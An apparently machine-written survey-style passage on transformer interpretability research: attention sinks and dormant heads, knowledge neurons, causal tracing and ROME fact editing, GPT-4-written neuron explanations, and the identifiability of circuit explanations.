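The length of the sink token's vector distinguishes a head that outputs almost nothing from one that broadcasts. If a head puts 95% of its attention on the sink and still outputs almost nothing, the sink's vector must be short. For example, if the output is no longer than 0.1 and no token's vector is longer than 4, the length of the sink's vector can be at most (0.1 + 0.05 × 4) / 0.95, or about 0.32. In a broadcast, the sink's vector has a normal length, and the head adds nearly the same vector at every position.

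Fesser and colleagues found both no-op and broadcast sinks in DINOv2, a family of image transformers. In the largest model, sinks in the early and middle layers mostly had vectors less than a fifth of the normal length, while a second group in deeper layers matched the description of broadcast sinks. Interventions supported this distinction. Setting a no-op sink's vector to zero barely changed the model's final representation of the image, but removing the attention to it was disruptive, presumably because the attention then went to tokens with longer vectors. Removing a broadcast sink's contribution did change the representation.

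They also trained image models with gates, which eliminated the no-op sinks but increased the number of broadcast sinks, so a gate replaces only one of the two functions. In image transformers, every position can attend to every other. It is unclear how common broadcast sinks are in models like GPT-2, where the first token can't collect information from the rest of the text. BERT's separator token can, but the evidence suggests that it acts as a no-op.

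Researchers also define "attention sink" differently. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, requires a sink to receive a lot of attention and carry little information, which excludes broadcast sinks. Fesser and colleagues define a sink by attention alone, so the term as they use it describes where heads attend and leaves open whether those heads are idle.

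## Are sink heads dormant?

A "dormant" head is one that contributes almost nothing. A head with an attention sink can be dormant on one text but not on another, and a large weight on the first token is only indirect evidence of dormancy.

### A toy task with two jobs

In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) call a head active at a given token if it adds a lot to the residual stream there and dormant if it adds very little.

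Bigram-Backcopy is a toy task used to study the difference. Each text begins with a start token, followed by characters from a vocabulary of 64. After most characters, the next one is chosen at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current character and come from Shakespeare's text. After three trigger characters ("t", "e" and the space), the next character repeats the one before the trigger. After "he", for example, the next character is "h".

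A model with one attention head and one MLP layer learned to use the head for copying and the MLP layer for its other predictions. At three of the 64 characters, called triggers, the head attends to the preceding character and copies it. At the other 61, it attends to the start token, which has the shortest value vector. When Guo and colleagues zeroed the head, the copying predictions became worse than random guesses, but the other predictions were unaffected, so the head is idle except at triggers. When they zeroed the MLP layer instead, the other predictions fell to about chance, while copying stayed much better than chance.

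They expect the same in language models. A head should go dormant on an input if the model can predict the next token without that head, and if adding information from ordinary earlier tokens would only make the prediction worse.

### Code and apostrophes

In Llama 2 7B, Guo and colleagues found that head 16.25 attends mostly to the first token on Wikipedia articles but to many different tokens on GitHub code. Zeroing its output raised the loss considerably on code but hardly at all on Wikipedia. The small change in loss would be weak evidence by itself that the head is dormant on Wikipedia, since later components can make up for a missing head, but the attention maps are also consistent with dormancy.

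Guo and colleagues report that many other heads depend on context too. They chose head 16.25 because the condition that activates it is easy to describe, so it may be a simpler case than most. The experiment shows when the head matters but not what it does with code.

The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B, which attends to the start token except after an apostrophe, switches much faster and can be dormant at one word and active at the next. Barbero and colleagues compare it to an "if-else" statement and call it a real example of the toy task Bigram-Backcopy. The heads switch in a similar way, but the one in the toy task is triggered by the current character and copies the character before it, while the one in Gemma is triggered by the preceding token and attends to that token. Barbero and colleagues also expect such sharp switching to fade in texts much longer than those the model was trained on.

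Ran-Milo treats both heads as natural counterparts of the task used in the proof that softmax attention sometimes needs a sink. A head that was always idle would fail at that task, because it must act when the trigger appears. "Dormant" therefore describes how head 16.25 behaves on Wikipedia and how the apostrophe head behaves after most words, but it is wrong as a general name for either head.

### Twelve ways to look for idle heads

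Two well-chosen heads can't show how common dormancy is. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, looked for idle heads in 14 language models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They compared six basic criteria:

| What the criterion measures | When a head counts as inactive |
|---|---|
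| Attention to the first token | The average weight is high |
| Spread of attention | Most positions attend to only a few tokens |
| Value vector of the first token | It is short |
| Value vectors of all tokens | They are short on average |
| Output at the last token | It is short |
| Output at all tokens | It is short on average |

Each criterion also has a version that divides the head's score by the average score in its layer, because typical values vary greatly between layers. This makes 12 criteria in all. For the average output length, the adjusted score of head h is

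score(h) = n̄ₕ / ((1/H) Σₖ n̄ₖ)

where n̄ₕ is the length of the head's output, averaged over all tokens in the text, and H is the number of heads in the layer. A head whose average output length is 0.2, in a layer where the average is 1.0, scores 0.2. It counts as inactive if the score is below a chosen threshold.

The researchers then zeroed every head that met a criterion and measured the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions. They chose the heads separately for each question. By varying the threshold, they found the largest share of heads they could zero while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. The table gives averages over the 14 models on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to).

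| Criterion | MMLU | PIQA | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to the first token | 4.61% | 10.01% | 6.90% |
| Best of the other criteria for each model | 12.18% | 21.38% | 14.45% |

Part of the gap comes from the comparison method, since the second row uses the best of eleven criteria for each model and the first row uses only one. But adjusted output length was the best criterion for 8 of the 14 models on MMLU, so the larger choice of criteria does not fully explain the advantage.

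The first-token criterion also fails because some models have other sinks, which has little to do with dormancy. OLMo 2 7B uses two sink tokens, and Qwen2.5 7B tends to use the second token. In the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 7B, the threshold that selected 15% of heads on MMLU was an average weight of only 0.077, so many of the selected heads were not first-token sinks in any ordinary sense. In the same model, the criterion found most of its "inactive" heads in late layers on MMLU but many in early layers on PIQA. The output criterion gave similar results on all three benchmarks.

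The criteria also disagree in Llama 3.1 8B, even though it uses its first token as a sink. When each criterion selects about 10% of the heads, all but the adjusted version of the first-token criterion share less than 19% of their heads with the first-token criterion, compared with about 10% by chance. The overlap might be larger if each criterion selected more heads, because far more than 10% of this model's heads can show a sink. Even so, the heads with the most attention on the first token are mostly not the ones with the shortest output vectors.

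### Removable heads and dormant heads

A head that a model can do without is not necessarily dormant. In the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 7B, the 15% of heads with the lowest adjusted output scores on MMLU included some whose output norms were almost half their layer's average. The researchers could remove these heads and more, 19.5% in total, while keeping accuracy within 1%. Some of the removed heads therefore added a fair amount to the residual stream, but what they added was redundant or irrelevant to the questions.

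Averaging a head's output over a text can also make a rarely active head seem inactive. Suppose that in a text of 100 tokens, a head's output has a length of 4 at one token and 0.05 at the other 99. Its average is about 0.09. If the layer's average is 1, the head counts as inactive at any threshold above 0.09, even though its output at one token is four times the layer's average. The apostrophe head could produce this pattern in a text with a single apostrophe. Under Guo and colleagues' definition, such a head is dormant at 99 tokens and active at one.

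The share of removable heads is also unstable. By the first-token criterion, no heads were removable on PIQA in Llama 3.1 8B, but 31.3% were in its instruction-tuned version. Yet Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that fine-tuning hardly changes the distribution of any of their scores. The difference probably comes from chance variation in accuracy around the 1% limit rather than a change in what the heads do.

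Multiple-choice questions are also a lenient test, because the model only has to rank a few answers in a single pass. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues did not test longer generated answers, where removing one wrong head can damage the rest of the answer. Their best criterion does not save any computation, since the model has to calculate a head's output vector before measuring the vector's length. They present the work as a way to understand idle heads, with faster models as a possible later use.

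They do confirm that dormancy depends on the input. As they lengthened three passages given to OLMo 2, the set of inactive heads changed under both the first-token and the output criterion. Fewer heads counted as inactive under the first-token criterion in longer passages, where each position has more tokens to attend to.

### Whether the same heads are always idle

Work on other language models suggests that some heads are idle nearly all the time. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, treat the sink as a volume control for each head. If the sink's value vector is zero, the head's output is

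output = (1 − Aₛ) Σ Ãⱼ vⱼ

where Aₛ is the attention weight on the sink, vⱼ is the value vector of token j, and the sum covers every token except the sink. The weights Ãⱼ are the remaining attention weights, rescaled to sum to 1. A head with 90% of its attention on the sink therefore outputs a tenth of what it would output if the sink were absent.

Fu and colleagues averaged the factor 1 − Aₛ over many tokens and texts to measure how much each head is used. In Llama 3.1 8B, some heads had high averages and many had very low ones. They found the same imbalance in two models with different attention mechanisms, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen3-Next 80B. In models they trained themselves, the imbalance grew early in training and then levelled off. They conclude that the models mainly use a fixed set of heads, and call this "head collapse".

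A head with an average of 0.05 might give 5% of its attention to ordinary tokens everywhere, or it might be fully active at one token in 20 and dormant at the rest. The average doesn't distinguish these cases. The apostrophe head would probably have a low average too. To support their conclusion, Fu and colleagues cite Sandoval-Segura and colleagues for the claim that models can lose more than 25% of their heads because these contribute little to any task. But that study's figure for MMLU was an average of 12% of heads, and the researchers chose the heads separately for each question.

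There is better evidence that some of this idleness is wasteful. Fu and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1 and 2 billion parameters, adding a loss term that penalises unequal use of the heads in a layer. They report that this improved performance with all three attention mechanisms, which suggests that low average use is not always the best arrangement for specialised heads.

Heads in image transformers also differ persistently in how prone they are to sinks. In one version of DINOv2, Fesser and colleagues found some heads with a sink on nearly 80% of images and others that never had one. This doesn't show that the sink-prone heads are idle on the images where they have a sink.

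### Equal sink weights, opposite effects

Evidence from models that process video, audio and text together directly challenges the dormant label. In *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026) removed heads from Qwen2.5-Omni one at a time and tested the model on a benchmark that checks whether sounds make a model report things that are not in the video, and whether the video makes it report sounds that are not there. The table shows the six heads they use as examples.

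| Head | Attention to the sink | Change in accuracy on video | Change in accuracy on audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 15, head 3 | 0.755 | +0.88% | +0.48% |
| Layer 18, head 12 | 0.663 | +0.26% | +0.87% |
| Layer 11, head 6 | 0.700 | +0.62% | +0.09% |
| Layer 24, head 10 | 0.776 | −3.43% | −0.48% |
| Layer 16, head 14 | 0.877 | −2.55% | −0.13% |
| Layer 14, head 12 | 0.750 | −1.32% | −0.44% |

The first and last heads attend to the sink almost equally, but removing one helped and removing the other hurt. Removing a head that contributed nothing would have changed nothing, so both kinds of result are evidence against calling these heads dormant. The harmful removals are the stronger evidence, because several of the gains are small enough to be noise and the examples come from the extremes of a larger set.

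The ablations don't establish Yoo and colleagues' inference that the sinks' value vectors carry useful information. A head with 75% of its attention on the sink still gives 25% to other tokens, and that 25% could account for the whole effect. The ablations do show that a high sink weight is not enough to identify a head that can safely be removed.

Yoo and colleagues' next experiment has a similar problem. They set the largest entry of the sink's key vectors to zero, which almost eliminated attention to the sink. Accuracy on one benchmark of videos with sound fell from 54.1% to 48.6%, and in a second model, SALMONN2+, from 51.7% to 37.8%. They take this as evidence that the sink's keys carry functional information. But the sink's attention must then go to other tokens, whose value vectors are longer, so the same damage would occur if the sink served only to absorb unneeded attention.

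They also propose that the sink's value vector acts as a shared bias, which a head adds at every position. When they turned the head outputs at other positions towards this vector, accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points on three sets of questions. These gains are compatible with a useful bias but too small to show that the unmodified model relies on one.

### Telling a resting place from a broadcast

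Testing whether the sink contributes anything requires changing its value vector while leaving the attention weights alone. Fesser and colleagues did this in image transformers while studying no-op and broadcast sinks.

They first trained small models on one task of each kind. In the no-op task, a head had to output zero for some tokens and reproduce the others. The head developed a sink with a value vector close to zero. In the broadcast task, a two-layer model had to add a rotated copy of one selected token to every position. The model developed a sink with a value vector about as long as those of other tokens.

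The broadcast also affected the rank of the head's output matrix, which has one row per position. If every position takes the same vector from the sink, the rows all point in the same direction, as (2, 4), (1, 2) and (1.8, 3.6) do, and the matrix has a rank of 1. Fesser and colleagues measured the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of them. It was about 1 in the broadcasting layer and higher in the other layer.

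One study classified the sinks in pretrained image transformers using the stable rank and the length of the sink's value vector, then replaced those vectors. Giving a no-op sink the value vector of a sink from another image had little effect on the model's final representation, but giving it the vector of an ordinary token was disruptive. This would be expected if the head needs the sink's vector to be short.

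Replacing a broadcast sink's vector with one from another image changed the representation much less than removing it did. The heads' contribution therefore matters but is largely the same for every image. "Broadcast" is an accurate label for this shared contribution, but it is misleading if it suggests that the sink collects and distributes a summary of the image.

In most language models, a sink on the start token can't contain such a summary, because that token can attend only to itself. The same limit applies to the first token in Qwen2.5-Omni, so a bias from that token can't describe the video. Sinks later in a text, such as full stops, don't have this limit because they can attend to everything before them.

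Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *BOS Summary*, let the start token attend to the whole prompt in one layer, without retraining the model. In four models that process images and text, average accuracy on four benchmarks rose by 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points over ordinary step-by-step prompting. They also report gains for two models on text-only tasks. Later layers gave less attention to the start token and more to the rest of the prompt. The models can therefore use information placed in the sink, but the experiment doesn't show that they get any from it in normal use.

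Fu and colleagues ran the most relevant test of the sink's contribution in text-only models. They set the first token's value vector to zero and found a negligible loss of performance. This suggests that heads in these models are close to dormant at positions where nearly all their attention goes to the first token.

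## Neurons and layers said to store facts

Each transformer layer contains an MLP as well as attention heads. Researchers have also labelled MLP neurons and whole MLP layers, most often as the places where a model stores facts such as "Dublin is the capital of Ireland".

Researchers often label a neuron by collecting the texts that activate it most and looking for what they share. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) found that the resulting label can depend on which texts are searched.

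### Top examples that change with the dataset

They ran BERT-base on 624,712 sentences from four collections and studied the 768-number vector that its last layer produces for the special token at the start of each sentence. They call each of these numbers a neuron, although they are coordinates of the model's output vector and not MLP neurons. For neuron 221, three of the collections suggested three different labels:

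| Collection | What the top sentences share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from Quora | They ask what a song means | "What's the meaning of Johnny Cash's song 'King of the Hill'?" |
| Wikipedia passages | They report an event and begin with its date | "On 20 August 2010, Queen's manager Jim Beach put out a Newsletter" |
| Novels | Someone takes out an object | "Lara pulled out the document Reed had supplied from Gresham's briefcase" |

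To see how common this is, two people looked for a pattern in each set of ten sentences, without knowing whether they were top sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern for 80% of the neurons, compared with 14% of the random sets. But they also found one for 82% of random directions, which mix the 768 numbers in arbitrary proportions. A clear pattern in the top sentences is therefore poor evidence that a neuron has a meaning of its own. Neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

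A map shows how this can happen. The ten easternmost villages in Norway are close together and share traits such as fishing, while the ten easternmost in Italy share others, such as olive groves, but none of these traits has anything to do with being far east. Similarly, BERT places related sentences near each other, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours and share a topic. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region of the space, so the topic changes with the collection. The third cause Bolukbasi and colleagues give is that people see patterns that aren't there. Their six annotators reported averages ranging from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per set.

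Some directions do have a stable meaning. The researchers checked whether a word becomes steadily more or less frequent across a neuron's activation range. It did for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs in any single collection, but for only 1.9% in all four. Chance alone would produce this pattern for 1.7% of pairs in one collection and almost none in all four.

The percentages may not apply to MLP neurons, but the problem with top examples does. Several polysemantic heads had a label that fitted one narrow set of texts, and tests on broader text revealed their other functions.

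### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) chose neurons by their effect on an answer. They built on Geva and colleagues' proposal that an MLP layer works like a memory, in which each neuron responds to a pattern in its input (the key) and adds a fixed vector to the residual stream (the value).

Their search used BERT-base, which has 36,864 MLP neurons, and prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank. If P(w) is the probability of the correct answer when a neuron's activation is w, and w̄ is its normal activation, the neuron's score is

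score = w̄ ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα

The integral adds up the gradient as the activation rises from zero to normal. If nothing else changes, the result is P(w̄) − P(0). For example, a neuron scores 0.08 if setting it to zero lowers the probability of "Dublin" from 0.60 to 0.52.

For each prompt, the researchers kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the top-scoring neuron. A neuron might score well because of the prompt's wording, so they compared several wordings of the same fact and kept only the neurons that most wordings shared. They adjusted this second cutoff until each relation, such as "capital of", had an average of two to five neurons per fact. Across 27,738 facts, the average was 4.13 neurons per fact, and most of these neurons were in the top layers.

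They then tested these knowledge neurons in three ways, with the most active neurons as a baseline:

- Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, compared with 1.5% for the baseline.
- Doubling their activation raised it by 31%, while the baseline lowered it by 1.3%.
- On text from the web, the neurons had an average activation of 0.485 when the text mentioned both Ireland and Dublin and the blank replaced "Dublin". It was 0.019 when the text mentioned only Ireland and the blank replaced a random word.

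The first test adds little because the score already measures the effect of setting a neuron to zero. The second test is more independent of the score. In the third, the two kinds of text also differ in what is missing, so a neuron that responds whenever a place name would fit the blank could show the same contrast.

The 29% drop is also relative, so a probability of 0.60 would fall to 0.43, which could still leave "Dublin" as the top answer. The experiments support the claim that these neurons help BERT express a fact, but the term "knowledge neuron" suggests that they store it. Some of the neurons seem to be tied to the relation rather than the specific fact, since two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average and two with different relations shared 0.09.

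### The same search finds grammar

If the search finds neurons that store facts, it should find nothing comparable for things that aren't facts. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the search to grammatical number. Using 1,000 pairs of sentences such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses", they looked for the neurons responsible for choosing "this", "that", "these" or "those".

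In BERT, they found one neuron for the plural and another for the singular. They identified the plural neuron for every combination of "these" or "those" with a noun, and the singular neuron for 93% of the combinations with "this" and 75% of those with "that". They identified neither neuron for the opposite number. By Dai and colleagues' measures, the grammatical patterns were about as concentrated as facts, and their neurons were in the same top layers.

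Niu and colleagues conclude that the plural neuron reflects which words tend to occur together more than it reflects a rule of grammar. Setting it to zero lowered the probability of plural words that had played no part in the search, including "both" and "several", as expected of a neuron for the grammatical plural. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which occurs more often with plural nouns but isn't a plural word, since English allows "scattered rioting".

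Suppressing the neurons had little effect on BERT's choices. The largest effect was a drop from 100% to 94.8% in the share of sentences where BERT preferred the grammatical word. For facts, the paper cites earlier tests in which changing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

They propose a weaker label, that MLP layers store "token expression patterns". This fits the evidence better, because it claims only that the neurons make certain words more likely in certain contexts. Their stronger evidence is that the neurons rarely decide the answer, which counts directly against the idea that a handful of neurons store a fact. Their finding that the same search also identifies neurons for grammar is weaker evidence. It shows that the method isn't specific to facts, but a model could still store both facts and grammar in a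 few neurons.

### Knowledge neurons since 2025

Balogh (2026) argues in *Darkness Visible* that these neurons don't store facts at all, at least in the last layer of GPT-2 Small. He repeated the search on 20 prompts. Eight neurons each ranked in the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, although the answers ranged from "Paris" to "Jupiter". Setting each prompt's top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average. Balogh concludes that the neurons are "routing infrastructure" that adjusts a prediction formed elsewhere, mainly by attention.

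This is weak evidence about the original label. It comes from 20 prompts and one layer of a different model, and Balogh leaves open whether the neurons in BERT store facts. The rise is also puzzling, because under Dai and colleagues' formula, setting a single high-scoring neuron to zero should lower the probability. Either the 20 neurons interact strongly or the two calculations differ. The replacement label is also uncertain. Removing the neuron that Balogh treats as indicating which route is active has almost no effect on the model's predictions, and he describes his routing program as diagnostic, not causal.

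By contrast, *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) found single MLP neurons in Qwen2.5 7B that respond to one person or thing, such as Barack Obama, across many prompts. Multiplying such a neuron's activation by a negative number made the model much worse at recalling facts about that entity, but the model could still write fluently and recall facts about others. For many entities, activating the neuron at a placeholder word let the model recall the facts again.

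These "entity cells" are good evidence that single neurons can matter for recall. But one neuron that gives access to many facts about Obama is more like an entry in an index than a store of any of those facts. Giving a neuron a negative activation is also a harsher intervention than removing it, because it can push the model into a state it never reaches on its own.

*The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) raises the more general objection that models often know more facts than they have neurons, so a neuron must serve several facts. The paper argues for using features instead, which can combine many neurons. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) still uses the original search to find "know-bias neurons", then strengthens them. For this purpose, the neurons need to influence the output but don't need to store anything.

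### Causal tracing

A second line of work asks which layers store a fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching that takes three runs of the model:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save its internal activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", so that it can no longer tell what the subject is and "Seattle" becomes unlikely.
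3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the saved activation at one token and layer.

The effect of that activation is

effect = P(Seattle | noisy subject, activation restored) − P(Seattle | noisy subject)

If the probability is 0.90 in the first run, 0.01 in the second and 0.41 in the third, the effect is 0.40.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability that the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL gave to the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject ("le" in "Needle") at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. The recovery peaked at 6.6 points for MLP outputs at that token and 1.6 points for attention outputs.

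They then restored the residual stream in an early layer but held the later MLP outputs at that token to their values from the noisy run, and most of the effect disappeared. Holding the attention outputs instead did not remove most of the effect. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), by some of the same researchers, repeated the experiment in GPT-J with a similar result, although attention in that model's earliest layers also had a strong effect.

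From this, Meng and colleagues proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the model recall facts about a subject when they process its last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. Niu and colleagues found that this division between an early MLP stage and a late attention stage disappeared for grammatical patterns and for many individual facts.

Tracing restores activations, so it can show that the middle layers carry information about the Space Needle, but not that their weights contain the fact. Meng and colleagues therefore edited the weights. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the second matrix W of an MLP layer as a memory. The key k is the pattern of neuron activations at the last token of the subject, and the value v is the output that makes the model give the new answer. Leaving out a correction for how keys are usually distributed,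 and taking k to have length 1, the edited matrix is

W′ = W + (v − Wk) kᵀ

Multiplying W′ by k gives v, as intended. A key at right angles to k gives the same output as before, so the edit should leave facts about unrelated subjects unchanged.

After each of 7,500 separate edits, GPT-2 XL was tested on whether it gave the new, false answer a higher probability than the true one. It did so in nearly all cases, and in 96.4% of cases when the prompt was reworded. For related subjects that should not have changed, the true answer was more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. An editing method based on knowledge neurons succeeded in only 28.7% of cases, slightly more than the 22.2% in which the unedited model already gave the false answer a higher probability.

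Edits generalised best at the last token of the subject and around layer 18, close to where tracing had found the strongest effects. The researchers took this as confirmation that the middle layers store facts. But the editing formula writes a new association whether or not the layer held the old fact.

### Editing works in the wrong layers too

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the link between tracing and editing for individual facts. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits at a given layer should work best for the facts that tracing finds there.

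They used 652 facts that GPT-J answers correctly and edited each one separately at nine of the model's 28 layers. They measured an edit's success as the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability,

success = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

An edit that raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.80 therefore scores 0.75.

At layer 6, the usual place for ROME edits in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. Across all edits, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

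Part of the reason may be that nearly all edits succeeded, which left little variation to explain. The average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last. But the researchers found the same lack of a relationship on a harder measure, how well edits carried over to new wordings. They also found it with GPT-2 XL, another dataset and other editing methods.

The two studies don't contradict each other, because Meng and colleagues compared averages over many facts. On average, the middle layers have strong tracing effects and are good places to edit, but a fact whose strongest effect is at layer 18 isn't necessarily easier to edit there.

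Hase and colleagues then tried editing tasks that were more like tracing. Success at erasing or strengthening a fact seems more likely to depend on where the fact is stored, but tracing results hardly helped to predict it. They helped most when the task was to force the right answer from a prompt with a noisy subject, which is the situation that tracing creates, but even then they explained only about 3% more of the variance.

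They don't conclude that tracing is wrong. In their view, tracing is used to find where the model carries information about a fact during a run, while editing depends on where to intervene to change the answer. The residual stream accumulates information over many layers, so an edit in one layer may override what other layers contribute. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and some happen to do so.

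This reply defends tracing but undermines the evidence from successful edits that was supposed to confirm it. If an edit can succeed in layers where the fact isn't stored, a successful edit doesn't show that the fact was stored in the edited layer. The same applies to any label based on changing a component and seeing the behaviour change.

It is also unclear how much such an edit changes a fact rather than a habit of completing certain words. Niu and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to output that someone with a toothache should see a lawyer instead of a dentist. When asked about "tooth pain", the model still answered with a dentist. After they edited it to give Rome as Canada's capital, it still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". Meng and colleagues had already acknowledged that an edit in one direction does not carry over to the other, and they treat the two directions as separate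 associations that need separate edits.

Recent results mostly support keeping the two questions separate. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced three prompts about the Eiffel Tower that all lead to "Paris", and the strongest layer was 16, 12 or 20 depending on the wording. The example covers only one fact, but if a particular layer stored that fact, the strongest layer should be the same for all three prompts.

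*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies LLaDA and Dream, two models that fill in masked words over several steps instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, tracing effects and editing success had a correlation of 0.98 across layers. In Dream, editing kept working in later layers where the tracing effect had faded, and the correlation was 0.33. Like the comparison by Meng and colleagues, these correlations are across layers, so even the 0.98 doesn't show that tracing can pick the best layer for a particular fact.

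Other papers still use the stronger label. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) traces Llama 3.1 8B before and after the training that turns it into an assistant, and reports that its "knowledge-storage locations" hardly change. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) cites the editing studies as strong evidence that MLP layers store facts. The evidence supports an important role for MLP layers in recalling facts, but a trace or a successful edit isn't enough to assign a fact to one layer.

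### Labels written by a language model

A large model has too many neurons for people to label by hand. In 2023, Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 write short explanations for about 300,000 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, based on texts that activated them. GPT-4 then used each explanation to predict the neuron's activations on ten passages, five that strongly activated the neuron and five chosen at random. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

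Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 explanations with a score of at least 0.8, which only about 0.6% of the neurons had reached. For each one, they asked two questions:

- Does the neuron activate whenever the explanation applies? A language model wrote sentences with up to 20 examples of the concept. The neuron responded to 64% of them on average, so 36% were false positives.
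- Does the explanation apply whenever the neuron activates? The researchers collected text that activated the neuron and checked whether it fitted. Only 50% did, and the other half were false negatives.

One neuron, for example, had the explanation "days of the week". It responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another, and it also responded in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Among the 300, explanations that GPT-4 scored higher were not more accurate.

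The original score can miss such errors because it samples only five top examples and five random passages. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The top examples all contain "2000", so only a random passage containing "2001" would expose the mistake. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is about 0.5%.

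Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affect how the model uses the concept. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2000 is" with "2001". If some neurons represent the year, then copying their activations from this prompt into "The year after 2023 is" should make the model answer "2001" there too. The researchers built similar tasks for numbers, verbs, times and places, and copied the activations of the neurons whose explanations mentioned the concept. In every category except numbers, this changed the answer about as often as copying randomly chosen neurons did. Choosing neurons by how closely their activations followed the concept changed the answer far more often, but it still took hundreds of neurons, and a single neuron was not enough for any task they tried.

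The causal result is less damaging to the explanations than it sounds, because Bills and colleagues claimed to explain what a neuron's activation correlates with, not what the neuron causes. The false positives and false negatives, however, are failures at the task they set themselves.

Later work has adopted parts of these tests. *The Birth of Knowledge* (2025) uses a language model to label the features of a sparse autoencoder, and keeps a label only if it predicts the feature's activity on new passages, half of which activate the feature. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) has a model pick the correct description of a feature from ten candidates, or pick the five passages out of ten that fit a description. *ADAG* (2026) has a model write two descriptions of each neuron, one for what activates it and one for the words it promotes, so one label no longer has to cover both.

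Testing a label on new passages shows whether it fits only the original examples. But ordinary passages that don't activate the neuron will rarely contain "2001", and passages that activate other features may not contain it either, so a label that is too broad can still pass both kinds of test. The older correlation score is also still used, for example to measure interpretability in *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025). A machine-written label is therefore a reasonable first guess about what activates a neuron. To find out whether it is too broad, someone has to write texts where the label applies and check that the neuron responds.

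## Can the evidence single out one role?

More than one label may pass the same tests. "Negative name mover" and "copy suppression" both fit what head 10.7 does in the indirect object task, and only the head's behavior on other text could distinguish them. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions allow only one value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense.

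### Counting explanations in tiny networks

They used networks small enough that they could check a very large number of candidate explanations. The networks were MLPs, which have no attention and so are not transformers, and they computed simple logical functions. One network, with two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

A common strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret its parts, as Wang and colleagues did for the naming task. Méloux and colleagues ran every sub-network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then interpreted each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, requiring the gates to agree with the activations at every step. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

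An invented neuron shows how several readings can fit:

| Inputs | Activation | Read as OR | Read as AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The neuron is an OR gate if activations above 0.5 count as "true", and an AND gate if only activations above 1.5 do.

Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for neurons that carry its intermediate steps. To test a match, they change a step in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network and check whether the two outputs still agree. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms on the XOR network and found 159 ways to place them in it, with both passing this test perfectly.

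As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first strategy. No network had exactly one circuit reading.

These counts probably exaggerate how much the explanations differ. Two explanations are considered incompatible even if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. The invented neuron counts how many of its inputs are 1, and a method that allowed this description would not have to choose between OR and AND. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise added in training, so few cases could rule out an explanation.

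Training one network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four functions. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had many explanations, with 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

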